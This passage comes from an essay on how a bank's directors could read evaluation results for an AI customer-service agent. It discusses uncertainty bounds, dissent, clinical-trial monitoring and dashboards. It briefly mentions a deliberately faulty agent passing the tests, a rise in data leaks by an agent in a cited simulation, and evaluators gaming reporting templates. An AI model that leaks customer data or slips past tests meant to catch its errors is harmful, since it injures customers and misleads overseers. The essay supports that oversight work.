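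| Weaknesses that could change the decision | All test customers wrote in standard English, and about 15% of real customers don't. The test can't detect double refunds after a time-out. An agent built to make that mistake passed. |
| Dissent | The head of customer service would allow refunds up to $50 now, because long queues also harm customers. The lead tester would not, because a cap makes each error smaller but no rarer. |
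| Options | 1. Launch for questions only, with staff approving refunds (recommended). The agent could still mislead a customer or disclose details. 2. Offer the agent to 1% of customers, with refunds up to $50. In 10,000 conversations our tests can't exclude about 70 harmful errors, and the limit allows 1. 3. Keep the present service until the larger tests finish on 31 March. |
| What reopens the decision | The larger tests, a new version of the model, a change to the filter or refund limit, or 4 harmful errors in the first 10,000 live conversations. |

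The answer is "not shown", which is different from "failed". A committee that read this as a failure might cancel a useful product, and one that read the zero as a pass might let the product pay out money on far too little evidence. Option 1 avoids both mistakes because the bank learns from live conversations while staff check every payment.

The bank's own limit created a gap in the comparison row, because the committee chose 1 in 10,000 without knowing how often its staff pay the wrong person. If staff do so 3 times in 10,000, the limit holds the agent to a much higher standard than the people it would replace. The directors may want that, since a faulty agent can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. But they should know they have made that choice, and a month of complaint records might be enough to estimate the staff rate.

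The dissenters should write their own row, because a manager who has lost patience with an objection rarely summarises it well. The larger tests have to include customers who don't write in standard English, and they must not exclude time-outs. Otherwise the committee would read about the same two weaknesses again in April.

### What clinical trials do

Medicine has long had committees that make similar decisions. A data monitoring committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians, independent of the company paying for a trial, who look at the results while the trial is still running. They can see which patients received the drug and how each group is doing, which the company and the doctors treating the patients usually can't. The committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, according to rules that everyone agreed on before the first patient joined.

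In 2002, the committee for a large American trial of combined hormone therapy, part of the Women's Health Initiative, recommended stopping the trial after an average of just over five years because breast cancer cases had crossed a boundary set in advance.

These committees have to allow for checking the data more than once. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm on a single look, five looks as the data build up raise the chance of at least one to about 14%, so the rules require stronger evidence at the early looks. The invented bank has the same problem with its live trigger. An agent at the permitted rate would make four or more harmful errors in 10,000 conversations only about 2% of the time. But if the bank applied the trigger to 12 batches of 10,000 in turn, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in five. Raising the trigger to five errors would cut that chance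 to about 4%.

The comparison has limits. A data monitoring committee follows one trial with a concurrent control group, and its members can read the raw tables. A bank's directors have several different kinds of tests to consider and perhaps twenty other risks on the agenda. The bank also can't hide results from its project team, because engineers need to see the failures to fix them.

The bank can copy the order in which people see the results. A panel of three, such as an outside statistician, an internal auditor and somebody from customer service, could receive the complete results at the same time as the project team and write the one-page report itself, so that the people with a launch date don't write the first summary. This would take a few days of work for each decision, which is probably too much for a tool that drafts internal emails but little for one that pays out money.

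### Traffic lights

Most risk committees know evaluation results as coloured lights on a dashboard. Lights have real advantages. A director can scan forty of them in a minute, and a change from green to amber between two meetings is hard to overlook. The trouble starts with the rule that assigns the colour, which usually compares the score with the target and ignores the uncertainty. The invented bank's results look very different if the colour depends on the whole interval, with grey for "we can't tell":

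| Measure | Result | Colour by score | Colour by interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, pass mark 70% | 83%, interval 74% to 89% | Green | Green |
| Harmful errors, limit 1 in 10,000 | 0 in 520, upper bound about 1 in 174 | Green | Grey |
| Bad requests blocked, target 90% | 361 of 400, interval 87% to 93% | Green | Grey |
| Customers who don't write in standard English | Not tested | No light | Grey |

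Only one of the three green lights stays green, and a measure that previously had no light now appears. Amber is a poor substitute for grey because people read amber as a mild problem that somebody is handling, while grey means that the committee is missing a fact.

Averages need the same care. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, giving Astra the instructions on when to ask first cut the overall rate of bad outcomes from 3.4% to 3.0%, which a dashboard would show as an improvement. Data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. That increase is small enough to be chance, but a bank worried mainly about leaks could not learn about them from the overall rating. Komarla and Szymanski's rule of setting a minimum for every quality deals with this. Reuel and colleagues went further and gave no grades or pass marks, so that readers see what is missing and judge for themselves. That suits researchers better than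 directors, who have to reach a decision by the end of the meeting.

A dashboard is most useful after launch, when the committee has approved a system and wants to know whether anything has changed. Each light should show the date and system version it refers to, and turn grey when engineers change the model. A dashboard is a bad basis for the first approval because a colour can't show options or dissent.

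### Does a template invite box-ticking?

The one-page report could become a routine exercise, as compliance forms can. After a few rounds, people may learn which phrases are accepted and write "no significant limitations identified". Directors would see a full page, but nobody would have thought any harder than before. The AAIMES Network expects evaluators to use templates more and more, and warns that rigid ones can encourage gaming. Reuel and colleagues add that forms evaluators have to fill in by hand duplicate work and are not widely used.

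McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by asking narrow questions that a stock phrase can't answer. They dropped vague prompts, such as whether a report describes how the developers made the test, and instead ask about the question writers' experience in the field and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. The rows on the invented bank's page that require a number work similarly. In the row for the number of conversations, "extensive testing" is not an acceptable entry, but "not measured" is, and directors can follow it up.

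A reporting template does not protect a committee against false figures. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests on its diesel cars, and even the most thorough reporting form would still have contained the false results. To catch false figures, someone outside the project team needs access to the evaluation logs.

The objection is strongest against long forms. A 28-item standard makes sense for a developer's technical report, which specialists will check line by line, but it would be too much for a bank's directors. They can read one page with eleven rows in full and notice when a row repeats last quarter's wording. The chair could also pick one row at each meeting, without warning, and ask to see the test log behind it. The committee should delete any row that has not affected a discussion in a year.
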